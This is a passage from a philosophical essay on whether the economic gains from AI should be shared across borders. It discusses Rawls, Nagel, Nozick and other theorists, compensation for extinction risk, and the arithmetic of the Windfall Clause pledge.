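The argument also avoids the levelling-down objection. In the solar storm example, nobody gained, by assumption. But if the storm hit the company that supports the imagined country, and new suppliers replaced it, the citizens could end up with the same $40,000 and a government that was free to say no. They would then have gained from the rich company's loss, even though nobody's income had risen.

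## Whether duties of equality cross borders

Statists hold that large gaps in income are unjust only between people who share a state, so no one owes foreigners an equal share. Cosmopolitans think principles of distributive justice apply to all people. Almost all statists accept a duty to help people in severe need, so the two sides mostly agree about someone who is starving. They disagree about cases like a middle-income country whose people live on $20 a day while AI makes a rich country ten times richer.

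### Rawls's duty of assistance

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities within a society are unjust unless they benefit its worst-off members as much as possible. Part of his reasoning was that nobody deserves to be born to rich parents. Critics such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge argued that, since nobody deserves to be born in a rich country either, Rawls should have applied the principle to the whole world. Many commentators see a tension here in Rawls's theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*.

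Rawls rejected this extension in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He proposed a duty of assistance towards "burdened societies", which lack the political traditions, skills or resources to govern themselves decently. A decent government in his sense respects basic human rights, consults its people and does not attack its neighbours, but it need not be democratic. The duty ends once a society can sustain a decent government by itself, even if its people are still much poorer than others. Rawls thought that money alone would rarely be enough, because a country's political culture matters more than its resources. He noted that Japan had done well with few natural resources, while Argentina had struggled with many.

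Rawls's duty of assistance can be large even though it ends at a cut-off. *How Demanding Is the Duty of Assistance?* points out that many of his critics agree that rich countries would end much of global poverty if they fulfilled it. Others accept a cut-off but want a higher one. *Global justice without end?* argues that assistance should continue until a society respects everyone's right to an adequate standard of living, not just to subsistence.

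AI might also raise the target even if the principle stays the same. If criminals could use AI to empty the banks of any country that lacked equally capable defences, that country's government would need those defences to run its own affairs, and a Rawlsian would have a reason to help provide them.

### Laws made in everyone's name

Rawls needs a reason why sharing a state makes such a difference. Thomas Nagel offers one in *El problema de la justicia global* (2015), the Spanish translation of an essay from 2005. A state forces people to obey its laws whether or not they agree, but it also makes those laws in their name and expects them to accept its authority. Citizens are therefore both subject to the system and, in a sense, its joint authors. That entitles each of them to ask why they should accept rules that leave them worse off because of their parents' class.

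In Nagel's view, a government does not have to show foreigners that its laws give them an equal chance, even when those laws affect them enormously. Immigration rules may decide the course of a would-be immigrant's life, but the government enforces them against him without claiming to make them on his behalf, so it does not have to justify them to him in this way. By the same reasoning, a government could refuse to sell advanced chips abroad without showing that foreigners would still have an equal chance to develop AI.

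Nagel thinks a state must respect foreigners' human rights, avoid harming them, and help those in extreme need if it can do so without seriously sacrificing its own ends. It also does wrong if it helps keep an unjust foreign regime in power. But he thinks that once even the poorest societies reached a decent minimum, they would have no further claim to redistribution. He admits that this view is very convenient for people in rich countries, though that doesn't make it false.

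Michael Blake reaches a similar conclusion in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy* (2001), but he starts from people's freedom to run their own lives. A state restricts that freedom when it enforces property and tax law. These laws largely determine who owns what, so the state must be able to justify people's relative shares to everyone it coerces. People abroad need freedom too, and poverty can take it away, so their absolute deprivation matters to Blake, but not how much they have compared with citizens of a richer state.

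Nagel's view seems to imply that dictatorship weakens people's claim to equality, since subjects of a dictator have little say in the laws and so are hardly joint authors of them. Participants in a Pomona College class raised this worry, and the college's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018) calls the result perverse if it follows. Nagel partly answers it in a footnote about colonial and occupying governments. He thinks such a government owes its subjects justice because it claims authority over them and expects their support, and so in some sense claims to rule in their name.

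On this answer, what the powerful owe people depends heavily on whether they claim authority over them. The foreign AI company described earlier, which pays everyone in a country $40,000 a year, can get laws changed because the payments might stop, but it claims no authority over anybody. Under Nagel's test, the company would therefore owe people less equality than a colonial governor would, even if they found the company just as hard to disobey.

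### Contribution and nationality

Andrea Sangiovanni, in *Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?*, denies that duties of equality depend on coercion. In an earlier article, he imagined a state that loses its police and army but whose people keep obeying the law and paying taxes. They would seem to owe one another the same things as before. He bases these duties on reciprocity instead. In his view, citizens together maintain the courts, markets and other institutions that each of them needs to plan and live a life, and they owe one another a fair return for doing so.

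People can be owed duties of equality without contributing as much as everyone else. Heaney (2016) explains in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism* that obeying the law and paying taxes are enough. Even in a state that provides only courts, police and an army, the rich depend on the poor to respect their property, and so owe them more than protection. International institutions have far less authority and cannot provide these basic goods without states. Sangiovanni therefore thinks duties to foreigners are weaker than duties to fellow citizens, though some still cross borders. In his view, members of the European Union owe one another more than they owe other foreigners, but less than fellow citizens owe one another.

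The political philosopher David Miller gives more weight to nations than to laws. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he argues that members of a nation share an identity and a public culture that determines what they should have equal amounts of. The world as a whole has no such culture. If one village has a school but no church, and another has a church but no school, it is hard to say whether the villagers have equal opportunities unless both villages value schools and churches in the same way.

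David Miller also thinks that a self-governing nation bears some responsibility for the results of its decisions, because those decisions would mean little if other countries always made up for any resulting losses. He still holds that everyone in the world is entitled to a basic minimum, that nations must not exploit one another, and that each should have a fair chance to govern itself.

Cosmopolitans answer that nationality is as arbitrary as eye colour. *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* sets out a reply. "Arbitrary" can mean that people did not choose a feature, or that the feature should make no difference to what they get. Nobody chooses a nationality, but it doesn't follow that nationality should make no difference, and anyone who says it shouldn't assumes a principle that nationalists reject. The logical point is fair, but nationalists need a principle too.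 It is easier to see why a shared culture would lead people to care about each other than why it would make a foreigner's poverty less unjust.

### Trade, patents and finance

Beitz argued in 1979 that even if duties of equality depend on shared institutions, as statists say, people already share such institutions with much of the world. He thought trade and investment had made the world a single system of cooperation, so its members needed fair principles for dividing what it produced. Heaney argues similarly that foreign trade and cross-border ownership of capital can involve the kind of reciprocity that Sangiovanni finds only within states.

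Pogge puts more emphasis on harm. He argues that international rules contribute to poverty, which affluent people usually explain by what goes wrong in poor countries, such as corruption. He compares their explanation to explaining pupils' results only by their abilities, when the quality of the teacher affects the whole class. One of his examples is that the rest of the world treats whoever holds power in a country as entitled to sell its oil and borrow in its name, which rewards people who seize power by force and leaves later governments with the debts. On this view, citizens of rich countries who benefit from such rules are involved in harming the poor, not merely failing to help them.

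International rules also carry penalties. Most members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must protect patents for twenty years, and a government that refuses can face trade sanctions. It may leave the organisation, but few countries could bear the economic loss.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's fifth argument for sharing technology builds on this debate. They describe the world economy as a system of cooperation on a huge scale that punishes those who break the rules and profoundly affects people who never chose to join it. These features make principles of justice apply within a state, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that some such principles apply to the world economy too. The present system would fail even undemanding principles, since hunger affects 650 million people and 150 million children are stunted. They blame this partly on trade rules that protect industries in rich countries,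 and on the difficulty of holding multinational companies liable for what they do abroad.

The last step of the argument is that an unjust economy creates duties for the people who control AI. This step relies on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's view that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it, and that the powerful may have a larger share. AI companies benefit from global supply chains, and they may soon have an unusual ability to raise living standards.

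This last step is weaker than the rest. The obvious remedy for an unjust trade rule is to change it, and an AI company has no vote at the WTO. Sharing AI would at best compensate people for a continuing injustice. But compensation is better than nothing while governments refuse reform, and it would be strange if a company could keep everything it gained from unfair rules because someone else wrote them.

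Nagel accepts that the world economy connects people across borders but denies that this creates duties of equality. Governments bargain over trade rules for their own citizens' benefit, and the rules they settle on are agreements between separate parties, not laws made in the name of everyone they affect. He concedes that some treaties create stronger institutions, such as the European Court of Justice, whose rulings are enforced by courts in EU countries, but he thinks even these institutions fall well short of a state.

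This reply works better against Beitz's point about cooperation than against complaints about coercion. Suppose a government stops a foreign farmer from selling her crop to willing buyers. Pomona College's notes raise the question of why she could not demand a justification, when citizens may sell to the same people freely. Nagel answers that the government does not ask for her acceptance. But it still uses force against her, and it seems odd that it owes people less explanation because it has never asked them to agree.

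Simon Caney argues that equality applies to persons as such, whatever institutions they share, so the world is already unjust if some people have much better opportunities than others because of where they were born. Beitz also stopped requiring existing cooperation in 1983. This kind of cosmopolitanism does not depend on disputed facts about trade, but a statist who doubts that unchosen inequality is unjust in itself will have less reason to accept it.

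### Between humanitarian aid and equality

Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006) that Nagel overlooks a wide range of duties international bodies can have, which go beyond humanitarian aid but don't require equality. In their view, when the WTO makes rules that countries cannot realistically escape, it should give some weight to the interests of everyone the rules affect and be able to explain its decisions to them. Samuel Freeman, who thinks distributive justice depends on cooperation within a society, also accepts that some standards of economic justice apply to global institutions.

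Nagel considers a related proposal, that duties grow gradually with the strength of the relationship. He is connected to the worker in the Philippines who assembles his computer, though less closely than to the New Yorker who irons his shirt, so on this proposal he might owe the Philippine worker a weaker kind of justice. Nagel doubts this because he thinks something more than cooperation is needed before people owe each other equal concern, and trade agreements do not provide it.

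He may be right about equal concern, but Cohen and Sabel make a weaker claim. If an international body set AI safety rules that kept poor countries from using cheap models, it would be reasonable to ask whether anyone had considered the harm to those countries. The body could answer without promising to make them as rich as the United States.

Nagel foresees that stronger institutions would change what governments owe. Rich countries want effective global bodies but not the duties that would come with them. A body that could inspect data centres anywhere and order companies to switch off a model would look more like a government than the WTO does. If it also claimed to act for everyone and demanded obedience, people in poor countries could start to ask for a fair share in its decisions and perhaps in the gains. A rich government that feared this might prefer a looser agreement with a few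 other governments, even if that made AI less safe.

Historically, rulers usually concentrated power first, and their subjects then demanded that they use it fairly. Nagel suspects that global justice, if it arrives at all, will arrive in the same order.

### Two societies, one of which industrialises

Rawls tests his cut-off on two countries with the same wealth and population, both of which govern themselves decently. One decides to save more and industrialise, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich, with, say, $40,000 per person against $20,000. Rawls thinks taxing the first to benefit the second would be unacceptable, since both peoples were free to decide. A global principle of equality without a cut-off could require the first to hand over $10,000 per person, and to pay again whenever the gap reopened.

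This verdict is persuasive when applied to the people who made the decision, but less so when applied to a twenty-year-old in the pastoral country who wasn't born at the time, or to an older neighbour who voted for factories and lost. Rawls and David Miller can reply that a people lasts for generations and cannot govern itself if outsiders cancel the results of its choices. But we don't usually think parents' choices settle what their children may claim. For example, a state would not refuse to educate a girl because her parents had chosen to work less.

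Suppose instead that the second country wanted to develop AI but could not, because it had too few engineers and no reliable electricity. It still governs itself decently on $20,000 per person. Rawls's official conclusion is the same, because the country has reached the target, but he can no longer defend it by saying that the country's people chose their position. David Miller can't use that defence either, although he can still say that nations have no common measure of equality. Nagel and Blake never relied on the choice. They hold that the gap is not unjust, whatever caused it, because the two countries share no coercive system.

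The case changes again if the first country kept the second out by blocking its purchases of chips. Blake would want a justification for that coercion, but it would not have to involve equal incomes. David Miller could object that the second country had lost a fair chance to shape its own future. Nagel would ask only whether the policy violated human rights or did harm. A government that feared the military use of AI might have an answer on both counts. None of the three would demand equality, but they could still demand that the first country lift the restriction or justify it.

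In the remaining variation, the second country sold clothes to the first until cheap robots took over the work. Its income per person falls by 11 percent, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, from $20,000 to $17,800. The first country's machines caused this loss, and nobody in the second country chose it.

Statists can reply that competition is not a wrongful harm. A bakery that loses its customers to a better one has no claim against its competitor. But within a state, the government can tax the successful bakery and support people who lose their jobs, and Nagel thinks the results of private contracts can be just because of this background. He says that nothing similar guarantees justice between states. He therefore cannot easily use the bakery to show that the foreign clothing workers' loss is fair, and can only say that this kind of fairness does not apply to it.

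Nagel says that humane concern should soften trade bargaining, and that the best way to do this at present is to let poor countries use their advantage in cheap labour. Cheap robots would destroy that advantage. Opening markets to a poor country's clothes would do little good if nobody wanted to buy them, so rich countries would have to help in some other way, such as by giving money or access to the robots.

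Rawls's theory also allows for claims beyond the duty of assistance. He assumes fair trade conditions, in which large, rich countries do not try to monopolise the market, and he says that unjustified effects of trade on the distribution between peoples would need correcting. Under this rule, the second country probably has no complaint if the robots simply cost less, but it might have one if a few companies controlled the robots and kept prices high, even though it had long passed the target.

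The result is more awkward for Sangiovanni. While workers in the second country sewed the first country's clothes, they could at least argue that they deserved a fair return for their contribution. As robots replace them, they contribute less, and their claim weakens just when they most need it. Workers in the first country face this problem less because they still contribute by obeying its laws. Unlike Caney's argument, Beitz's original argument has the same weakness as Sangiovanni's, since it also depends on cooperation.

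Most statists therefore still reject a duty to equalise in all these cases, but only Nagel and Blake can give the same reason each time. The disagreement is about countries that already have working institutions and a decent minimum. Many people in the poorest countries lack that minimum, and statists have reasons to help them regardless of whether anyone chose or caused the gap.

### Displaced workers at home

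Politicians in a rich country may accept some duties to foreigners and still say that citizens who lose their jobs to AI come first. Statism supports this priority because the law that let companies replace those workers was made in the workers' name, and the workers have to obey it. Even cosmopolitans can allow some priority for compatriots. Nagel compares their position to private property in a just society, where people can pursue their own goals as long as the system as a whole stays fair. A government could likewise look after its own citizens first if global institutions kept the overall distribution fair.

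How much this leaves for foreigners depends on what "first" means. If it means that a compatriot's well-being counts for more, poor foreigners can still have the stronger claim, because a dollar raises their well-being much more. To favour a displaced worker on benefits of $20,000 a year over someone abroad on $1,000, a government would have to count its citizen's well-being more than 20 times as heavily as the foreigner's at η = 1, and about 89 times as heavily at η = 1.5.

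"First" could also mean that nobody at home may end up worse off because of AI. This would still leave a great deal to share. If AI raised output by only 2 percent in a country that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly as much as the United States, the increase would be $600 billion. Even if millions of people lost their wages, the government could tax the winners to restore everyone's old income, and the country would still have the whole $600 billion left. (This ignores the cost of collecting the tax and any profits that go to foreign owners.) A little over half of it would pay the $318 billion a year that Sahoo and colleagues estimate for nearly ending extreme poverty. If AI doubled output, the same $318 billion would be about 1 percent of the increase.

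The answer is very different if the government must first achieve full justice at home. Under Rawls's domestic principle, it should improve the prospects of its worst-off citizens as much as possible, and it could always find a use for another dollar, so foreigners would wait forever. But neither Rawls nor Nagel puts the claims in that order. Rawls's duty of assistance applies even to societies that still have poor citizens of their own, and Nagel thinks people owe humanitarian help whatever justice requires. A statist can therefore put displaced workers ahead of foreigners who merely have less, but has no good reason to put those workers' full share of the gains ahead of basic help for starving people.

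Many of the foreigners will also be displaced workers. If the same machine replaces a worker in Ohio and one in Dhaka, statists usually say that each worker's own government should help her. But the Bangladeshi government probably cannot tax the machine's owner, and it has also lost the tax revenue from the factory that closed.

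## The objection that the gains belong to those who made them

The arguments so far differ on what would make a division of AI's gains right, but they rest on the assumption that the gains are available to divide. Many people reject that assumption because they think the gains already have owners.

Suppose a founder gives up a safe job to start an AI company. She hires engineers at wages they accept, buys chips from willing sellers, and raises money from investors who know they may lose all of it. Most companies like hers fail, but hers builds a system that a billion people each choose to pay $20 a month for. She has not robbed or deceived anyone. If a government then takes part of the proceeds for strangers who did none of the work and put up none of the money, it wrongs the founder, her employees and her investors, however much good it does, just as a thief wrongs his victims even if he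 gives the money to a children's hospital.

People who accept this objection may mean that the founder is entitled to the money because of how she got it, or that she deserves it because of what she did. These claims have different implications, and some replies work much better against one than the other.

### Entitlement and free exchange

The best-known defence of entitlement is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his theory, people justly hold whatever they fairly acquired when nobody owned it, or received by exchange or gift from someone entitled to it, regardless of how much others have or need. The theory also requires past injustices to be corrected. Nozick objects to treating goods as if they came from nowhere, waiting to be distributed, because "things come into the world already attached to people having entitlements over them."

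Nozick asks readers to start from whatever distribution they think is just, such as equal shares. A million fans then each pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, and people who stayed at home still have everything they had before, so Nozick thinks no one can complain of injustice. To keep shares equal, a government would have to forbid such payments or keep confiscating the proceeds.

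The case for the AI founder looks the same, but people who don't buy from her may be in a different position from the fans who stayed at home. A garment worker in Bangladesh can lose her job because other people bought robots that run on the founder's system. Nozick notices that an exchange can change what a third party is able to do, and his theory limits what owners may do to others, but only weakly.

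### Deserving the money

People can deserve something without being entitled to it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an athlete who has trained hard misses her chance to compete. No rule entitled her to a place, but many would say she deserved one. Someone can also be entitled to something they don't deserve. In Nozick's theory, a man who inherits AI shares from an aunt is entitled to them even if he has never worked, and Nozick does not claim that people deserve everything they hold.

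Anyone who claims that developers deserve their income has to say what they deserve it for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two common answers, effort and performance, and performance can include what a person contributes. If two teams work equally hard and one happens to find the crucial method first, they deserve the same on the basis of effort, but the lucky team deserves more on the basis of contribution. Luck of this kind is common in science, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention the example of penicillin, which was discovered in a stray Petri dish.

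The economist Gregory Mankiw argues that people's pay should match their contributions, a principle that Noahpinion's *I get what you get in ten years, in two days* (2013) quotes from one of his essays. In *Defending the One Percent*, Mankiw (2013) imagines an equal society in which an entrepreneur like Steve Jobs gets rich from a product, such as the iPod, that makes life better for everyone. He argues that in a competitive economy without externalities (costs or benefits to outsiders) or public goods, everyone would earn the value of what they add to output, and the government would not need to change anyone's income. Kershnar's *Giving Capitalists Their Due* makes a similar case for investors, arguing that they generally deserve their profits and losses because of what they contribute to the general welfare.

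By this standard, innovators may even be underpaid, since Nordhaus estimated that they kept only about 2.2 percent of the value they created. The economist Robert Solow replied to Mankiw that people would be less alarmed about the richest 1 percent if they were mainly innovators of this kind (reprinted in part in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*). Successful AI developers fit Mankiw's picture better than most rich people do. But if another company would have built the same system a year later, they contributed only a year of earlier access, which is worth much less than the system itself.

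Desert also protects less income than entitlement does. Suppose an AI company makes $100 billion, including $40 billion that it earns only because it bought its rivals and raised prices. If the rivals sold willingly, Nozick would probably let the company keep all $100 billion, but the $40 billion does not seem to reward any contribution. Even without monopoly, Mankiw's conditions do not hold for AI, because developers rely on published science, which is a public good, and may expose outsiders to serious danger. Napoletano, in *Desert or dignity?*, goes further and denies that income from a job is something people can deserve.

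### What owners must leave for others

Nozick has to explain how anyone comes to own things that nobody owned before. John Locke thought people did this by mixing their labour with those things. Nozick finds this puzzling, since someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea seems to lose the juice rather than gain the sea. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that owning something gives everyone else a duty to keep off it, and that it is unclear how one person could create such a duty alone.

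Locke required that a person who takes something leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick requires only that the taking not make others worse off by ending their free use of the thing, unless the owner compensates them. Losing the chance to claim the thing themselves, or losing customers to competition from the new owner, does not count. The garment worker therefore has no complaint under Nozick's condition.

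He illustrates the condition with a water hole and a drug. Someone who owns the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if he didn't cause the others to dry up. But a researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may sell it only on his own terms, even if people will die without it, because making the drug hasn't deprived them of anything they had before.

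An AI system resembles the drug much more than the water hole, because its developer buys the chips, and the texts the developer copies remain available to everyone else. Nozick's condition also covers purchases, so it might apply if one company bought nearly all the world's electricity or computing power. He doubts that a free market would ever lead to this.

It could also limit patents. Nozick thinks a patent should not stop someone who independently invents the same thing. Since people seldom try to reinvent what already exists, he suggests that patents should last roughly as long as others would have needed to make the invention themselves. If a rival would have built an equivalent AI system after eighteen months, the patent would last about that long. But this would only let competitors build their own systems, without giving strangers any money. A company that keeps its model's weights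 secret doesn't need a patent anyway.

The condition is so weak partly because Nozick compares people's position with a world where nothing had ever been privately owned. Such a world would be very poor, so almost everyone today is better off than they would be in it. He admits that he has not fully worked out which comparison is right. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point to philosophers such as Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne, who defend a global trust for natural resources. Under this trust, people who use up resources would owe the rest of humanity a return.

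At present, a claim based on natural resources would be fairly small. Nozick cites an estimate that unimproved land and raw materials account for at most 5 percent of American national income. But in Korinek and Stiglitz's extreme case, where machines can replace workers completely, all the long-run gains go to the owners of natural resources. Who rightly owns land and minerals would then matter more than who built the AI. Similarly, if AI made it possible to settle other stars, Nozick's weak condition might allow the first company there to claim all of them, because nobody is using them now, though Locke's own wording would not.

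### Inherited science and everyone's data

The founder in the example paid for her chips but not for the mathematics that AI is built on. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh trace AI's logic back to Leibniz and Boole, and point out that modern developers also depend on publicly funded research, universities, electricity grids and data from the public internet. They conclude that developers owe something in return for the knowledge they inherited and for what people contribute today.

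Nozick had already rejected debts of this kind. He imagines that some of your 364 neighbours find a public address system and assign everyone, including you, a day to entertain the street with music and funny stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. When your turn comes after 138 days, he thinks you have no obligation to give up a day. He also thinks no one may throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. He sees even less reason to pay people for benefits that others provided at no cost, so he concludes that the language and institutions we inherit do not create "a general floating debt" that society can collect.

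Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that Nozick's cases involve benefits people receive whether or not they seek them, whereas AI companies actively collect knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it.

This answers part of Nozick's objection, since nobody forced the companies to download anything. But active use shows only that a company wanted the benefit, not that the people who provided it had set a price. A student who learns physics from free lectures and later invents a better battery also used the lectures actively, but few people would say she owes everyone on Earth part of her income. If a company copied books that their authors were selling, the authors may have a good complaint, even in Nozick's terms, but it would be their complaint and not humanity's.

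A better basis for the debt is the norm, common among scientists, that people who draw on shared knowledge should add to it. A company that builds on published research and hides its own methods breaks this norm. The obvious remedy is to publish, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that some findings are too dangerous to publish. They also think a company can often contribute more by paying for the education and health of people who will advance science. That is a good reason to fund schools in Malawi but a weaker one to send cash to an elderly farmer there, who needs the money and is unlikely to use it for research.

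Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that Nozick was specifically concerned with whether others may enforce such a debt. A company might therefore have a duty of fairness to give something back even if nobody may force it to pay. On this reading, people could rightly condemn a company that kept everything, but a government would need another justification for taxing it.

The argument from present contributions covers miners, teachers, transport workers and taxpayers. The obvious reply is that companies already pay taxes and pay their workers and suppliers. Nozick describes joint production as a series of voluntary deals in which people receive roughly what they add. He also argues that people can tell contributions apart, since otherwise employers would not know whom to reward.

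But this method fails when several contributions are each essential. Suppose an AI system worth $100 billion needs both a company's engineering and an old theorem. Removing either one loses the full $100 billion, so the company and the mathematicians cannot both be paid what they add. The theorem is free because anyone may use it, so its price is a poor measure of how much it contributed. Someone who accepts only Nozick's entitlement theory can ignore this problem because the mathematicians gave their work away, but anyone who thinks pay should match contribution has to address it. This is why Mankiw's exclusion of public goods is so important.

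The argument from contributions does not easily justify sharing with everyone, however. Most people in low-income countries are not online, so they cannot have written much of the text that trains AI models. Payments in proportion to contributions would mostly go to educated people in rich countries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace all the contributions in detail, and that the best practical course is to make sure everyone benefits. That would be a fair reason to ignore small differences between people's contributions, but not large and obvious ones.

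They also quote the philosopher John Broome's view that weaker claims must still be partly satisfied. On that view, a poorly paid Kenyan who labelled training data may have a claim to more, and a fisherman whose taxes once paid for a teacher may have a very small claim.

### Payment for danger

Bostrom and colleagues offer a reason for sharing that does not depend on who produced the gains. They assume the transition to superintelligent AI carries some risk of human extinction. A little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share that risk without having agreed to it. They argue she should in fairness get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well.

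The claim applies to everyone alive at the time because extinction would kill everyone. It does not depend on whether a person is poor, has helped to build AI, or lives in the same state as the developers. Statists should find it easier to accept than a global duty of equality, because they generally agree that countries must not harm foreigners.

Companies usually pay for harm after it happens, but nobody could collect damages after extinction. Bostrom and colleagues want policymakers to consider compensating people for the risk itself when the victims would be dead or those responsible could not pay in full. Nozick reasons similarly. He considers banning a risky act, allowing it if the people it harms are compensated, and allowing it if everyone it puts at risk is compensated. Where the danger is death, he suggests that paying everyone at risk may be the next best option, since nobody can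 compensate the dead. He also thinks those who benefit from pollution should compensate those it harms. A supporter of entitlement therefore cannot easily dismiss the girl's claim as a request for charity.

Everyone imposes some risk on others, for example by driving, and we don't pay each other for it. Nozick discusses Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks, because each gets the right to do the same. The girl gets no such right from AI developers, because she has no comparable danger to impose on them. Nozick also worries about the huge cost of measuring each person's risk and making all the payments. For extinction, at least, nobody would need to measure individual differences, because the risk is much the same for everyone.

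It is much harder to say how much she should get. One method uses the extra pay people accept for dangerous work. Suppose a worker in a rich country takes a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death for $500 more a year, and a worker in a poor country accepts the same risk for $10. If AI carried a 1 percent risk of extinction, which is a hundred times as large, the first worker would get $50,000 at the same rates and the second would get $1,000. It seems wrong to pay the poor worker a fiftieth as much for the same danger when she accepts so little only because she badly needs the money.

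Paying everyone the same avoids this, but the total depends heavily on the rate. A single payment of $1,000 to each of eight billion people would cost $8 trillion, while $50,000 each would cost $400 trillion, more than the world produces in several years. People would probably also demand more than a hundred times as much for a risk a hundred times as large, especially if their children would die too. But AI might cure diseases that would otherwise have killed them, and it seems reasonable to count that towards what they receive. Bostrom and colleagues likewise warn against charging innovators for the harm they may do to others while ignoring the good.

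If the danger is large, the argument may justify stopping the project, not just sharing its proceeds. Nozick says that we need not compensate someone for preventing them from playing Russian roulette on us. A company that imposed a 10 percent risk of extinction would look more like that player than like a driver, and compensating people would not make its conduct acceptable. If the danger is negligible, people have almost no claim to compensation. Payment for risk makes most sense between these extremes, where the danger is real but the project is still worth pursuing.

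### A share, but not an equal share

The reply from risk is the strongest answer to the objection, at least if transformative AI is dangerous, because it relies on a principle that defenders of property already accept. The reply from shared knowledge seriously weakens the claim that developers deserve all their profits, but has much less force against the claim that they are entitled to them. Nozick's version of the Lockean condition gives people abroad almost nothing unless AI makes natural resources far more valuable.

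None of these replies supports equal shares. A company could compensate people for the danger it exposes them to and for its use of public science, and still be thousands of times richer than they are. If its profits then doubled, these replies would give them no claim to more. The replies are also compatible with developers earning a fair return on their effort and investment, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's Central Claim allows too.

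A fair return may be large, because it has to cover failures. If investors put $10 billion into each of ten AI companies and nine go bankrupt, the tenth has to return $100 billion for the investors as a group to break even. Still, a firm with the $5 trillion in annual profits imagined in *The Windfall Clause* could pay that back in about a week.

Governments may be able to fund large transfers with only part of the income from AI. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) models how productive AI must become before the United States could use this income to fund payments worth 11 percent of its economy. If the government captures about 15 percent of the income, AI must be 5 to 7 times as productive as today's automation at the tasks it can automate. If the government captures a third, the figure falls to about 3.2, and full nationalisation lowers it further, but by less.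 The model covers one country's payments to its own people, and sending money abroad would leave less for them.

Nozick's followers could still object to any tax that shares the gains abroad, but they have no reason to object to a firm's voluntary pledge to share them. O'Keefe, Flynn and their colleagues propose that firms pledge part of any future windfall before anyone knows whether they will succeed. People who later buy shares in such a firm know about the pledge when they buy, so sending the money abroad takes nothing from shareholders that they were entitled to keep.

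## What sharing costs: incentives, leakage and delay

People build less of something if others take the proceeds, so a levy meant to share the gains from AI could also shrink them. The size of this effect depends on which part of the income the levy takes.

### Why a levy on rents deters less

Suppose investors will pay for a data centre only if they expect a return of at least 10 percent a year, because they could earn that elsewhere. One proposed data centre would return 12 percent and another 60 percent. A 25 percent levy on all profits cuts these returns to 9 and 45 percent, so nobody builds the first one. A levy that takes half of any return above 10 percent leaves 11 and 35 percent, so investors build both. For every $100 each project requires, the second levy raises $26 a year, compared with $15 under the first.

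The income above 10 percent is a rent, meaning more than was needed to get the project built. In theory a government could take nearly all of it without changing anyone's decision to invest, but in practice it doesn't know the minimum return investors would have accepted. That minimum is especially hard to judge in AI, where the successful companies' profits also have to make up for the failures. Taking most of those profits afterwards would make investors more cautious next time. Unlike an oil field, an AI company may also be able to shift its profits or its next data centre abroad when taxes rise.

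A levy on rents also has a smaller base than a levy on all capital income. The capital taxes that Growiec and colleagues favour would raise more, but much of the money would come from the ordinary return on building one more robot, so they could slow the investment that growth depends on. Relying on rents also gives governments a reason to tolerate monopolies. In Nayebi's model, opening AI markets to competition can reduce the income available for sharing, even though customers may be better off.

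### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues designed their proposed pledge to take mostly rents. It works like an income tax on a firm's profits, with rising rates and brackets set as shares of world output. The firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on profits above that.

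In their example, a firm earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. Because the rate never exceeds 50 percent, the firm always gains by earning more.

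The expected cost of the pledge is small when a firm signs it, because a windfall is unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a firm in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of owing this sum every year from 2060 on. Using a discount rate of 10 percent a year, they estimate an expected cost of $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Discounting at that rate over the 41 years from 2019 to 2060 gives about $1 billion, which is still small for a large company. They compare the pledge to stock options. In 2005 Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options that seemed reasonable for a company worth about $100 million, and he later made over $5.3 billion from them before tax.

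Competition could still make firms reluctant to sign. If the firm's only hope of profit is that 1 percent chance of $5 trillion a year, the pledge lowers its expected annual profit from $50 billion to about $45 billion. Investors choosing between two otherwise identical firms would prefer the one that hadn't signed.

Under this schedule, the firm could also avoid paying by splitting up. Twenty companies with profits of $250 billion each would all fall below the first threshold and owe nothing, so the contract would have to treat companies with the same owners as one. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting. They also suggest that the pledge could excuse firms whose combined burden of taxes and donations became too heavy. That might help recruit signatories, but it would let a rich country's tax office take money that would otherwise go abroad.

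### What the schedule would raise in 2026

World output will be about $126 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The $126T Global Economy in One Giant Chart*, which uses International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections. The first threshold is therefore $126 billion in profits, and the 20 percent rate starts at $1.26 trillion.

Anthropic is far below this level. Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) that the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Even if all $17 billion of its third-quarter revenue had been profit, that would be only $68 billion a year.

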